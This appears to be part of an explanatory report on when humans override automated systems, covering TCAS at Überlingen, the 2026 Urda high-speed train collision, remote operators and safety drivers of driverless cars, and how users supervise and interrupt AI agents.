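A second remedy is to make TCAS respond when one crew does not comply. Reversing the advisories would have helped at Überlingen, by telling the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew to keep descending. Both aircraft carried version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse advisories but instead strengthened the original ones. The aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart vertically. European rules now require version 7.1, which has revised reversal logic for aircraft that keep converging in this way.

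A reversal protects against one crew's override only if the other crew obeys a second, contradictory instruction within seconds. The radar study recorded five reversals as second advisories, too few for a useful compliance rate. Reversals and advisories that strengthened the first one totaled 29, and pilots followed nine of these correctly by the strict method. That method penalizes slow responses heavily, but these advisories also leave pilots the least time to respond.

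Flying the manoeuvre automatically reduces dependence on the pilot's reaction time. According to 50 Sky Shades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to do this partly because it worried that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus also describes a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. Having fewer advisories could matter as much as flying them well, because a crew about to level off anyway may regard the advisory as a false alarm. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots delay their response until they reach the height the controller assigned.

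Automation may not help equally with every advisory. In Pritchett and Fleming's runs, an automatic response increased the share of advisories that pilots complied with fully, but it greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. They give no reason in their summary. Pilots may have disconnected the automation when it steered towards the traffic, in which case they would still have overridden the system, but at a different moment.

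### When a pilot may still refuse

Pilots keep some discretion because TCAS has limited information. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it has only partial data on its own aircraft's condition. A pilot who receives a ground-proximity warning along with an advisory to descend should override the advisory, because avoiding the ground comes first. The Tupolev's manual already gave the ground warning priority in 2002.

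Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason for not following an advisory. American guidance in 2001 allowed crews to disregard one if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could ensure separation, though they then took responsibility for the result. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night they had no visual reference for judging its height or path reliably. A pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

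Pilots are commonly thought to override more advisories at low altitude, where aircraft are slower, because visual sightings are more likely there. This is plausible, although Michalski and Drozdowski write that their data contradict it because crews also failed to follow advisories at high altitude. For climb advisories, their strict method classed 30 per cent of responses below 10,000 feet as opposite, compared with 9 per cent above. Part of that gap may come from the method, which counts an aircraft that is slow to stop descending as moving the wrong way.

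Under German rules in 2002, a pilot who decided not to follow a TCAS advisory was never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because TCAS might have coordinated with another aircraft without the pilot knowing. Staying level leaves the other aircraft room to escape, but moving the opposite way may take that room away, even if the crew had good reason to distrust the advisory.

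## The Urda train collision of October 2026

Unlike an aircraft, a train can stop where it is, so automatic railway protection stops trains when something fails. People then have to decide when the trains can move again. On 28 October 2026, a computer fault on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville caused the protection system to stop about six trains. Controllers in Madrid told one of them to resume at normal speed, and it ran into the back of another outside Urda station, in the province of Toledo.

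The collision killed 69 people, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2 December 2026). *Un mes de la tragedia de Urda* (Bustos, 2026) reported that about twenty of the injured were still in hospital a month later. Nobody has reported that AI was involved.

Information about the causes is preliminary. AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigation authority, has published one information note, dated the day after the crash, and three safety recommendations. In principle, it has a year to publish its final report. A separate criminal investigation continues under seal.

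### Stopping trains and starting them again

The line's protection system, LZB, is an older German design that communicates with trains through a cable, monitors their speed continuously and can apply the brakes. When it fails, trains can run under a fallback called BSL (lineside signalling block), in which drivers follow the signals beside the track and controllers send them formal messages by phone. Because LZB no longer monitors the train, safety depends much more on the signals and on controllers checking that the line ahead is clear.

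Controllers can also require the driver to run on sight, which means going slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle or stop signal that comes into view, and no faster than 40 km/h. A high-speed train needs at least 2 kilometres to stop from 200 km/h, according to *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026). Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so from 40 km/h it would be about 80 metres, plus the distance the train covers while the driver reacts.

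Under a directive from Adif, the state company that runs the tracks and the control centre, a train may resume under BSL after certain LZB failures only if the block section ahead (the stretch of line between two signals) is free of trains. Óscar Puente, the transport minister at the time, described a similar rule, under which the rear train waits until the one in front has left the section. Bustos thinks that both trains were in the same section, but writes that the protocol called for running on sight. These accounts differ on whether the rear train should have moved at all, but none of the rules they describe would have allowed it to run at normal speed.

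Restarting the trains overrode an automatic safe stop. The trains couldn't stay on the line indefinitely, so the controllers were right to step in at some point, but if the preliminary accounts hold up, they did it badly.

### From the fault to the collision

AITAT's note gives the times of the fault and the collision. Most of the times in between come from recorded calls published in Sur in English's *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (2026). Others come from the stationary train's data recorder, as described in Telecinco's *La maquinista del Iryo alertó a sus pasajeros del peligro* (2026), and from a press reconstruction of train movements. The recordings were leaked. A court is investigating the leak, and unions have called the recordings partial and out of context, according to OKDIARIO's *Una juez abre diligencias por la filtración de los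 audios de Adif*.

The train that crashed was an AVE, a high-speed service of the state company Renfe. The train ahead belonged to its competitor Iryo.

| Time | AVE | Iryo train ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8.31 | Driver reports the LZB fault | Continues slowly |
| 8.36 | Controller orders it to resume "at normal speed"; driver queries this and the controller confirms it | |
| 8.38 | | Comes to a complete stop at Urda's entry signal |
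| 8.41 | | Driver reports that she has stopped; controller gives her almost the same order |
| 8.43 | First clear record of movement | |
| 8.48 | | Driver reports that LZB will not restart and she is still at the signal |
| 8.51 | Calculated speed of 236 km/h | |
| 8.53 | Hits the Iryo at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h | |

Before giving the order at 8.36, the controller hesitated between two standard messages. Telecinco's *Las lagunas de la versión de Óscar Puente* (2026) explains that "LZB 3" tells the driver to run on sight and "LZB 4" allows normal running. The controller said on the phone that he was getting confused because others had told him the fault was about to be fixed. He asked whether the system would reconnect and whether it would fail again, then chose LZB 4. He may have chosen the message for a system he expected to recover, but this is a guess based on a few recorded sentences.

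The Iryo was still moving when he gave the order. An engineer quoted by Telecinco said that seeing one train moving and another stopped could make someone assume the moving one was unaffected, and that the difference should have raised the alarm.

The AVE apparently did not leave at once. *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sur in English, 2026) gives a reconstruction in which the first clear sign of movement came at 8.43, two minutes after the Iryo's driver told the control centre that she was standing at the signal. According to Igea, the AVE was accelerating from 8.36. The later start fits better with the minister's statement that the train ran about 25 kilometres before the collision. To cover that distance in ten minutes, it would have had to average 150 km/h, which is plausible for a train that exceeded 200 km/h on the way.

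The controllers therefore seem to have had one chance to cancel the order before the train left and several more while it was running. At 8.51 the train was near kilometre 111, almost 8 kilometres short of the Iryo. By Igea's figures it needed about 3 kilometres to stop from 250 km/h, so even a warning then could have prevented the collision. The published recordings contain no such warning. When the Iryo's driver called at 8.48, the controller told her that it was no problem and that she should go whenever she could.

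Many people were in a position to notice. Igea counts at least five staff responsible for monitoring the track and the two trains, and the minister said 16 controllers were in the room and their screens were working. The inquiry will have to establish what those screens showed and whether any alarm sounded.

### Three drivers and almost the same order

Controllers told at least three drivers to resume at normal speed, and each responded differently. The AVE driver asked, "At normal speed?" and proceeded after the controller said yes. The driver of the Iryo train in front of him thanked the controller and accepted the order, but her train would not restart.

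The third driver was taking another Iryo train from Seville towards Madrid and was about 50 kilometres from the crash site. According to the minister's account in El Español's *Puente describe el caos del control de Adif* (2026), the driver told the controller on the call that the order couldn't be for normal running and had to be for running on sight. The controller agreed and corrected the order, and the train went on at a lower speed.

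None of this shows that the AVE's driver was careless. He noticed something odd about the order and raised it with the people responsible for knowing where the other trains were. The third driver's case ended differently partly because the controller answered by correcting himself. If the controller had done the same here, people might now cite the AVE driver's question as the check that worked.

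The AVE's driver also could not see a train some 25 kilometres ahead, and in the published calls nobody told him about it. In La Voz de Galicia's *Los maquinistas, al límite* (2026), a train driver who is also a UGT union official said that drivers must be able to trust the orders they receive. The official is partly defending the profession, but the statement describes the arrangement accurately enough, since a driver who treated every order as suspect would be hard to direct around a fault.

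Every train that LZB had stopped needed the control centre's permission to move again. The minister, Puente, said the AVE had a red signal and a target speed of zero, but this may not have been reason enough for the driver to refuse. González (2026) reported in *Spain's Transport Minister puts blame on Adif control centre* that Puente criticised the centre rather than the driver. It is also unclear which signals the AVE passed on its way and what they showed.

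We also don't know whether the two drivers faced the same situation, because they were travelling in opposite directions on different parts of the line. No one has published the full call with the third driver, and AITAT had not yet interviewed any of the drivers when it wrote its note. One reply from each driver is not enough to establish an operator style.

The wording of the two replies may still matter. A controller can simply answer yes to a question, but when a driver states the rule, the controller can check the order against it. The third driver needed to know only that normal running was wrong after this kind of failure, not where any other train was. Railways could teach drivers to challenge orders this way, though two short exchanges are too little evidence to credit the outcome to phrasing.

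When the third driver challenged the order, the controller corrected it for that train only, and the correction never reached the AVE. The reports don't give the time of the driver's call, so it may have come too late to help. If it came earlier, it was a warning that other trains might have received the same bad order, and somebody should have checked the orders to all of them.

At Überlingen, a copilot's objection failed when the controller repeated his instruction. At Urda, too, a confirmation from the control centre settled the driver's doubt without adding new information. The minister said that an operator, a supervisor and another worker had handled the instructions, but a second operator adds little if both start from the same mistaken idea of the fault.

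### A wrong order or a chain of failures

Puente called the decision to restart the AVE "inexplicable". He said that LZB had worked properly, the trains were standing safely, staff could see where each one was, and there was no emergency that required haste. In response to talk of fatigue, the minister said that the controller who gave the order had been at work for two hours. Infobae's *El operario de Adif que dio al AVE la orden de avanzar* (2026) reported that Puente also said he was not a judge and would wait for the investigation. On 30 October the controller declined to make a statement to the Guardia Civil, the police force investigating the crash, so there is no public explanation from the controller.

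In its note, AITAT instead describes a "chain of faults, instructions and actions" that led to the collision, and says the necessary mitigating barriers did not work. It plans to investigate the LZB faults, along with environmental, organisational and procedural factors. AITAT says that all hypotheses remain open, and a wrong order would be one of the instructions in its chain, so Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) overstated the note's findings by presenting them as a rejection of the minister's theory.

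Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different remedies. If one person made an inexplicable decision, Adif might replace or retrain that person. AITAT's account also requires explaining why the order seemed reasonable to the people who gave it and why nothing stopped the train afterwards.

The available evidence supports looking beyond a single decision. Controllers gave almost the same order to at least three drivers, which suggests a shared misunderstanding of the procedure more than a momentary slip. The hesitation over LZB 3 and LZB 4 also suggests this. The choice between 40 km/h and normal speed depended on picking one of two nearly identical labels, while colleagues were saying that the fault would soon be over.

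The minister's strongest point is that there was time to correct the order. The Iryo's driver called twice to say that she wasn't moving, and it is hard to see why nobody connected her calls with the train behind. But relying on someone to make that connection is a weakness. The engineer interviewed by Telecinco argued that the system should raise an alert or intervene when the screens show one train closing on another, rather than leave everything to the controller's judgement.

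In the British signalling centres, the interlocking normally limits the harm from a bad override to delay. At Urda, whatever protection remained under BSL did not prevent a wrong permission from leading to a crash. A needless or badly executed override can therefore be much more dangerous when the automation has failed, because some of the usual protection against human error is gone.

### Pressure to restore traffic

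*Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that the Guardia Civil is examining whether controllers were under pressure to get trains moving. Nobody has published evidence that anyone pressured the Atocha controllers that morning, but unions had complained about such pressure for years. In January 2026, Adif's works council wrote to the company's president about "constant pressure" on control-centre staff, and the controllers' union SCF gave the example of a colleague who had to transmit 104 formal messages in one shift while watching the trains on screen.

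The minister replied that the number of staff at the Atocha centre had risen from 70 in 2012 to 133. El Español's *Los controladores cargan contra el presidente de Adif por callar* (2026) reported that unions said staffing had not kept up with the growth of the network and its traffic, and that they disputed his suggestion that stationary trains meant less stress. They have a good case on the second point, because a stopped train gives the controller more to do. Its driver needs a phone call and a formal message before it can leave.

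Wrong permissions during faults also featured in earlier Spanish accidents and near misses. In 2019, two trains collided head-on near Castellgalí, in Barcelona province, and a driver died. Investigators found that some controllers routinely used exceptional procedures that bypassed mandatory checks. Nine of the 12 departures that the investigators examined were irregular. Controllers had also dismissed as false a correct indication that the track was occupied. This mistrust of automation had a fatal result. The investigators did not list pressure among the causes.

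Two months later at Mataró, also in Barcelona province, a storm left signals stuck at red, and a controller sent a train along a route with the points in the wrong position. The driver, running on sight at low speed, had time to see the points and stopped. Unlike the driver who challenged the order in October 2026, this one did not have to spot a mistake in what the controller said.

### Recommendations and the state of the inquiry

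In early November, AITAT recommended applying that precaution more widely. La Región's *La investigación de Urda pide limitar la velocidad de los trenes* (2026) reported three recommendations from AITAT. Trains on high-speed lines should provisionally run on sight whenever they resume under BSL after a fault in the normal protection system. Adif should revise its control-centre procedures for switching to the fallback and returning to normal. AITAT also called for an assessment of the risks of the switch itself. It described these as preventive measures that do not prejudge its findings on the causes.

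The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the minister's claim that running on sight was already an elementary rule when LZB was down. If that rule had covered every such restart, there would have been little need to introduce it provisionally. More likely, normal running was allowed in some circumstances, and the controllers had to decide whether this was one of them. A temporary rule for every restart removes that choice until Adif revises the procedures.

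The government's plan, approved on 3 November, keeps services on the line reduced until a newer European protection system, ERTMS level 2, is in place and a special safety audit is complete. La Voz de Galicia's *La jueza autoriza reparar la vía de Urda* (2026) gives early 2027 as the provisional date for both. The newer system may fail less often, but controllers will still need a safe way to restart trains after a failure.

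By 2 December the line was still closed, and El Español described the technical inquiry as being at a very early stage. AITAT's rail branch had filled only nine of its 15 posts, and in late November it borrowed two colleagues from the air and maritime branches to inspect the site again. The European Union's rail agency is also advising it. According to El Español's *La Agencia Ferroviaria de la UE llega a España* (2026), the minister and the heads of Adif and Renfe had by then left office, before investigators had established why the order was given.

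Once trains return, running on sight during a fault would cause long delays. At 40 km/h, a train would take more than an hour and a half to cross the 63 kilometres that the fault affected. With several trains queuing and thousands of passengers late, controllers would have a strong incentive to declare the fault over and lift the limit. The revised procedures will therefore have to specify what a controller must check before restoring normal speed, including the position of the train in front.

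## Safety drivers and remote operators of driverless cars

A driverless car that can't find a way to continue usually stops, and someone may then have to help it move again, as controllers had to help the trains near Urda. That person may be in the car or viewing its camera images from an office in another state. Companies have many titles for these jobs, but there are three main roles.

| | Safety driver | Remote operator | Remote assistant |
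|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | In the car | Control centre | Control centre |
| **When they pay attention** | Throughout the drive | After a request for help | After a request for help |
| **How they override** | Steer, brake or switch the system off | Take over the steering and speed | Give advice that replaces the car's plan, if the software accepts it |
| **Typical serious error** | Missing a hazard | Stepping in but driving badly | Giving a wrong answer |

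Remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can only advise the vehicles (Aurora, 2026), while those at Tesla can also drive them. Advice is an override only if it replaces an action the vehicle was going to take. The software can also reject the advice, which leaves the final decision to the software.

Some jobs don't fit the table neatly. When Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin, Texas, it moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. At May Mobility, another driverless-car company, remote assistants can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes, so their work is more like that of a bail judge who receives a recommendation.

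### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a clear example of a missed override because a camera inside the car recorded where the safety driver was looking. The car was a prototype, and its software does not show what driverless cars can do today.

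The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modified Volvo that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. The timings for the software's last second and a half before impact come from *Blind Spot*, a summary of the case.

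| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Software detects Herzberg; speed is about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Attention is on her phone for much of the approach |
| 1.5 | Software plans to swerve around what it treats as a stationary object, then identifies a moving bicycle and drops the plan | |
| 1.2 | Car is slowing gradually, at 40 mph | |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
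| 0.2 | Alert tells the driver that the car is slowing down | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The software detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. At 45 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop. The safety driver looked up less than 20 metres before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

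Uber had left all emergency braking to the driver. Its developers had disabled the self-driving system's own emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*. Uber also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking, which its officials said was incompatible with the self-driving system, as Streetsblog USA reported. Disabling both systems avoided needless braking, but the only alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

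The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its rival Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have noticed the first looking at a phone. Uber later admitted that it had underestimated how hard the drivers' task was.

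One crash can't show whether this driver was less attentive than her colleagues. The NTSB ruled out her licence, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and intoxication as factors, so checks on any of these would not have identified her as a risk. It described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which suggests other drivers were at risk too. Footage of her colleagues on the same route would show how unusual she was.

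After the crash, Uber made the car depend less on its driver. It made the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while the computer was driving. Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible given how early the old software detected her.

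### Five Tesla crashes under remote control

Tesla has run a self-driving taxi service in Austin since June 2025. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Tesla replied that its staff drive cars remotely only as a last resort, after trying other measures such as giving advice, changing the route or nudging the car a short distance. They can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph.

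By September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes of cars under remote control to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August.

| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
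|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Car would not move forward; operator accelerated and turned left | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Safety monitor in the car had asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
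| August 2026, Austin | Car was in an alley between a utility pole and a large rubbish container | The container | 1 mph |

The damage was mostly minor. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* reports that the safety monitor in the July 2025 car had minor injuries. Neither that car nor the one that crashed in January had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The three later crashes happened at much lower speeds than the first two. Tesla may have become more cautious, but five cases are too few to show a trend.

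These look like overrides in which someone has a good reason to step in but does it badly. The Houston case is less clear. Tesla wrote that its automated system "was being supported remotely" when the car went onto the grass, which doesn't establish who or what steered it there. The operator then hit the stump while trying to recover the car.

A remote operator has to judge distances from delayed camera images. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.2 metres at 9 mph but only about 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph. Delay could therefore have contributed to the January crash, but it is a less likely explanation for the Dallas crash, where the operator may simply have misjudged the gap. Tesla did not tell Markey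 how long its delays are.

Remote control may matter more as more cars are built without steering wheels. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way.

### Why five crashes give no crash rate

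Measuring the risk of remote driving requires both the number of crashes and the number of times operators took over. Five crashes would be a rate of 1 per cent if there were 500 takeovers, but 0.01 per cent if there were 50,000. Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers, and Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

NHTSA's crash data can't show how often remote operators intervene successfully. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, so a remote operator who gets a car out of an alley without hitting anything leaves no crash report. Electrek writes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true by definition. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) treats "teleoperators intervening 5 times"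 as a reason to doubt Tesla's claims of autonomy, but crash data can't support that count of interventions because they omit the successful ones.

Tesla's reported mileage is no substitute. The company reported more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. That total leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor on board, begins after the first of the five crashes, and doesn't separate out any miles driven by a remote operator.

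By September, Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi crash reports, and about one in seven involved a car being driven remotely. If remote operators drove 1 per cent of the miles, their rate of reported crashes per mile would be roughly 16 times the rate for the rest of the driving. Tesla says remote driving is rare, so the true share of miles could be smaller and the ratio higher.

That would not show that the operators are worse drivers than the software. Tesla brings them in only after the car has got stuck and other remedies have failed, so they do much of their driving in places where any driver might have a minor collision. The software does the easier driving, and when it stops in a difficult alley before hitting anything, no collision is attributed to it. It would be fairer to compare the operators with the employees Tesla would otherwise send to drive the cars out by hand. For that comparison,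 Tesla would need to record the outcomes of both methods in similar situations, including how long each left the car blocking the road.

Crash data for cars with safety monitors is similarly incomplete because, as Electrek points out, the monitors prevent an unknown number of crashes. A car whose monitor often steps in just in time may have fewer reported crashes than a much better car whose monitor rarely needs to.

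### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives its remote staff less power over the car. In its 17 February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants but stays in control. An assistant might check whether someone is still in the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software uses or rejects the advice, and the assistant returns to the pool.

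The one exception is that a specially trained employee could move a stopped car off a high-speed road by prompting it forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training.

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drives more than four million miles a week. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, while a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo says the assistants do not continuously watch any of the cars, although The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes them as monitoring all 3,000. That would be about 43 cars per assistant, which one person would be unlikely to watch well, given that the driver in Tempe failed to watch a single car.

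This arrangement spares assistants the long, uneventful monitoring that encourages complacency. However, they can step in only when the software requests help. If the software makes a mistake without detecting anything ambiguous, it sends no request. Waymo accepts this limit, writing that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, which it leaves to the software.

Waymo treats the number of requests as a commercial secret, but its other figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week. The cars drive four million miles in that time, so assistants can spend less than 11 seconds on each mile, even if they are never idle. This rules out constant guidance, but a car might still receive advice every few miles or only once in hundreds of miles.

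Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. This is a good reason not to count each request as an override. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which is much closer to an override rate, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

The software's ability to reject advice does not always prevent harm. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo's software is designed to reject an unsafe path, such as one that a cyclist is about to enter. A wrong answer about the scene may be much harder for the software to detect, since the scene's ambiguity triggered the request for help.

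Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated pictures. Either is possible, but the typical delay from Waymo's overseas centres is a quarter of a second, which is very short compared with the time a bus spends picking up children. The error rate is also unknown, because Waymo declined to list the incidents in which remote assistance played a part. Wrong answers that the software rejected, or that happened to do no harm, would be even harder for outsiders to find.

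Aurora designs its lorries to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody responds to a request. A late answer should therefore matter less than a wrong one, since the result is a delay. The interlocking on British railways limits the effect of one kind of human failure in the same way.

### Differences between operators

For years, California required companies testing driverless cars on its roads to report disengagements, occasions when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. The number of disengagements per mile is an override rate for a whole fleet, but it is hard to compare between companies. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the software is identical. The standard reports recorded the vehicle and whether a person or the system ended the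 automated driving, but they did not identify the driver, so readers couldn't tell whether some drivers took over much more often than others.

Companies could learn much more from their own recordings by simulating what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Engineers have to assume how other people on the road would have reacted, but the simulation can give an estimate of which overrides were needless.

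Remote operation should be even easier to study, because it leaves a record of who did what. Aurora links every session to the specialist's user ID. Waymo logs every interaction and measures how correct its assistants are and how long they take. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests to check whether the operator acted correctly. The companies' replies to Markey describe these checks but include no results for individual operators, even anonymously.

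Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether a company's errors come from a few people or from everyone, whether the assistants who answer fastest make more mistakes, or whether someone who is accurate one month is still accurate six months later.

Waymo is well placed to measure how its remote assistants differ. It matches each request with an available assistant who has the right certification, so assistants with the same certification and shift probably get a similar mix of requests. Angelova and colleagues used a comparable feature of court shifts to compare bail judges. Waymo already trains assistants on playbacks of real events, so it could also remove chance differences in the requests by showing many assistants the same recording.

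The results would also help Waymo decide how to respond to errors. It currently withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That makes sense if most assistants would have answered correctly, but if half of them give the same wrong answer to the same recording, Waymo needs to change the question or the pictures it shows them.

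## People supervising AI agents on computers

A Waymo car contacts a remote assistant only when its software requests help. Many AI agents that work on a computer request permission much more often, and their supervisor may answer dozens of requests a day.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or operating a web browser. The user gives it a goal, such as finding a cheap flight or fixing a software bug. The model takes the web page or files as input, chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it finishes or gets stuck, or until someone stops it.

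With step-by-step approval, the agent proposes each action and waits for the supervisor, who can override it by refusing. Alternatively, the supervisor can let the agent act without approval, watch it work and step in if necessary. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and describes two ways of stepping in. Users can interrupt the agent by pausing or stopping it, or take over and do some of the work themselves.

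If its supervisor leaves the room, an agent carries on unless it needs approval. Requiring approval does not protect against a supervisor who is present but not paying attention. Some agents require users to watch them work on sensitive sites such as banking sites, but Feng and colleagues warn that these users may still become complacent or distracted.

### Four groups of web-agent users

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded how 20 people supervised the same web agent. The participants, aged 20 to 30, each completed 20 tasks on real websites. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent worked through CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each proposed action and lets the user allow it, pause the agent or take over.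 The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so people would probably correct a current agent less often.

The researchers described each person's behaviour with four measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of times the person took control ÷ all actions by person and agent |
| Intensity | Person's actions ÷ agent's actions |
| Position | Average point in the task at which the person acted, from 0 (start) to 1 (end) |
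| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acted again |

Frequency and intensity are both override rates, but frequency is based on how many times a person takes control, while intensity is based on how many actions they take while in control. Someone who takes control once and makes six clicks adds one intervention to the frequency measure and six actions to the intensity measure.

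An algorithm called k-means then sorted the participants into four groups with similar measurements:

| Group | How often they intervened | When | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, with many actions | Fairly late | Alternated control with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | Left the agent to finish |
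| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Returned control to the agent |

Unlike an ordinary override rate, the handback rate distinguishes people who return control to the agent after intervening from those who don't. Two people may each intervene once per task, but if one corrects a search filter and lets the agent continue while the other does the rest of the job by hand, the second person gets much less benefit from the agent.

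Guo and colleagues call the groups stable and the patterns consistent across tasks, but they report no statistic to support this. K-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting four groups does not show that there are four natural types of user. The groups may also overlap. In the data used to adapt prediction models to each group, takeover users intervened in 11 of 131 steps (8 per cent) and hands-on users in 37 of 296 (13 per cent), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

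The researchers could have tested the groups better by sorting people using only the ten shared tasks, then checking whether they fell into the same groups on the tasks they chose themselves. Without that check, the groups describe how 20 people behaved over an hour or so, and may not be lasting operator styles. A single session can be misleading, as with the British signaller who intervened very differently on two similar afternoons.

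The total override rate is uncertain too. The paper reports 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions in total, which would make 35 per cent of all actions human, but its averages per task imply only about 500 human actions, or 16 per cent. The larger total may include clicks to pause and resume the agent, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Predicting when someone will step in

Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. The remaining users intervened in about 37 of the 251 test steps. The best specially trained model predicted 16 interventions. Eight of those predictions were correct, so it missed about 29 interventions.

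Its overall accuracy was 85.3 per cent, the same as it would have scored by always predicting that nobody would intervene. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 per cent comes from comparing the trained models with their untrained versions, which did very badly, with one predicting an intervention at almost every step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, correctly predicted 21 of the 37 interventions but raised about 74 false alarms.

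Even a perfect prediction of when users will intervene may not show when they should. The study did not measure whether interventions prevented harm or which of the agent's mistakes users missed. Participants said they stepped in not only to correct errors but also to add preferences they had forgotten to mention or to help with things the agent couldn't handle, such as a captcha. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst failures.

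In a follow-up, the agent asked for help only when a model predicted the user was likely to intervene. Sixteen people tried it, including four from the original group, and their average ratings were 36.8 per cent higher than those for the earlier agent. People may well prefer an agent that interrupts them less, but the ratings don't show whether they caught more or fewer of its errors.

### Approving less but interrupting more

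Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people, but the company is reporting on its own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

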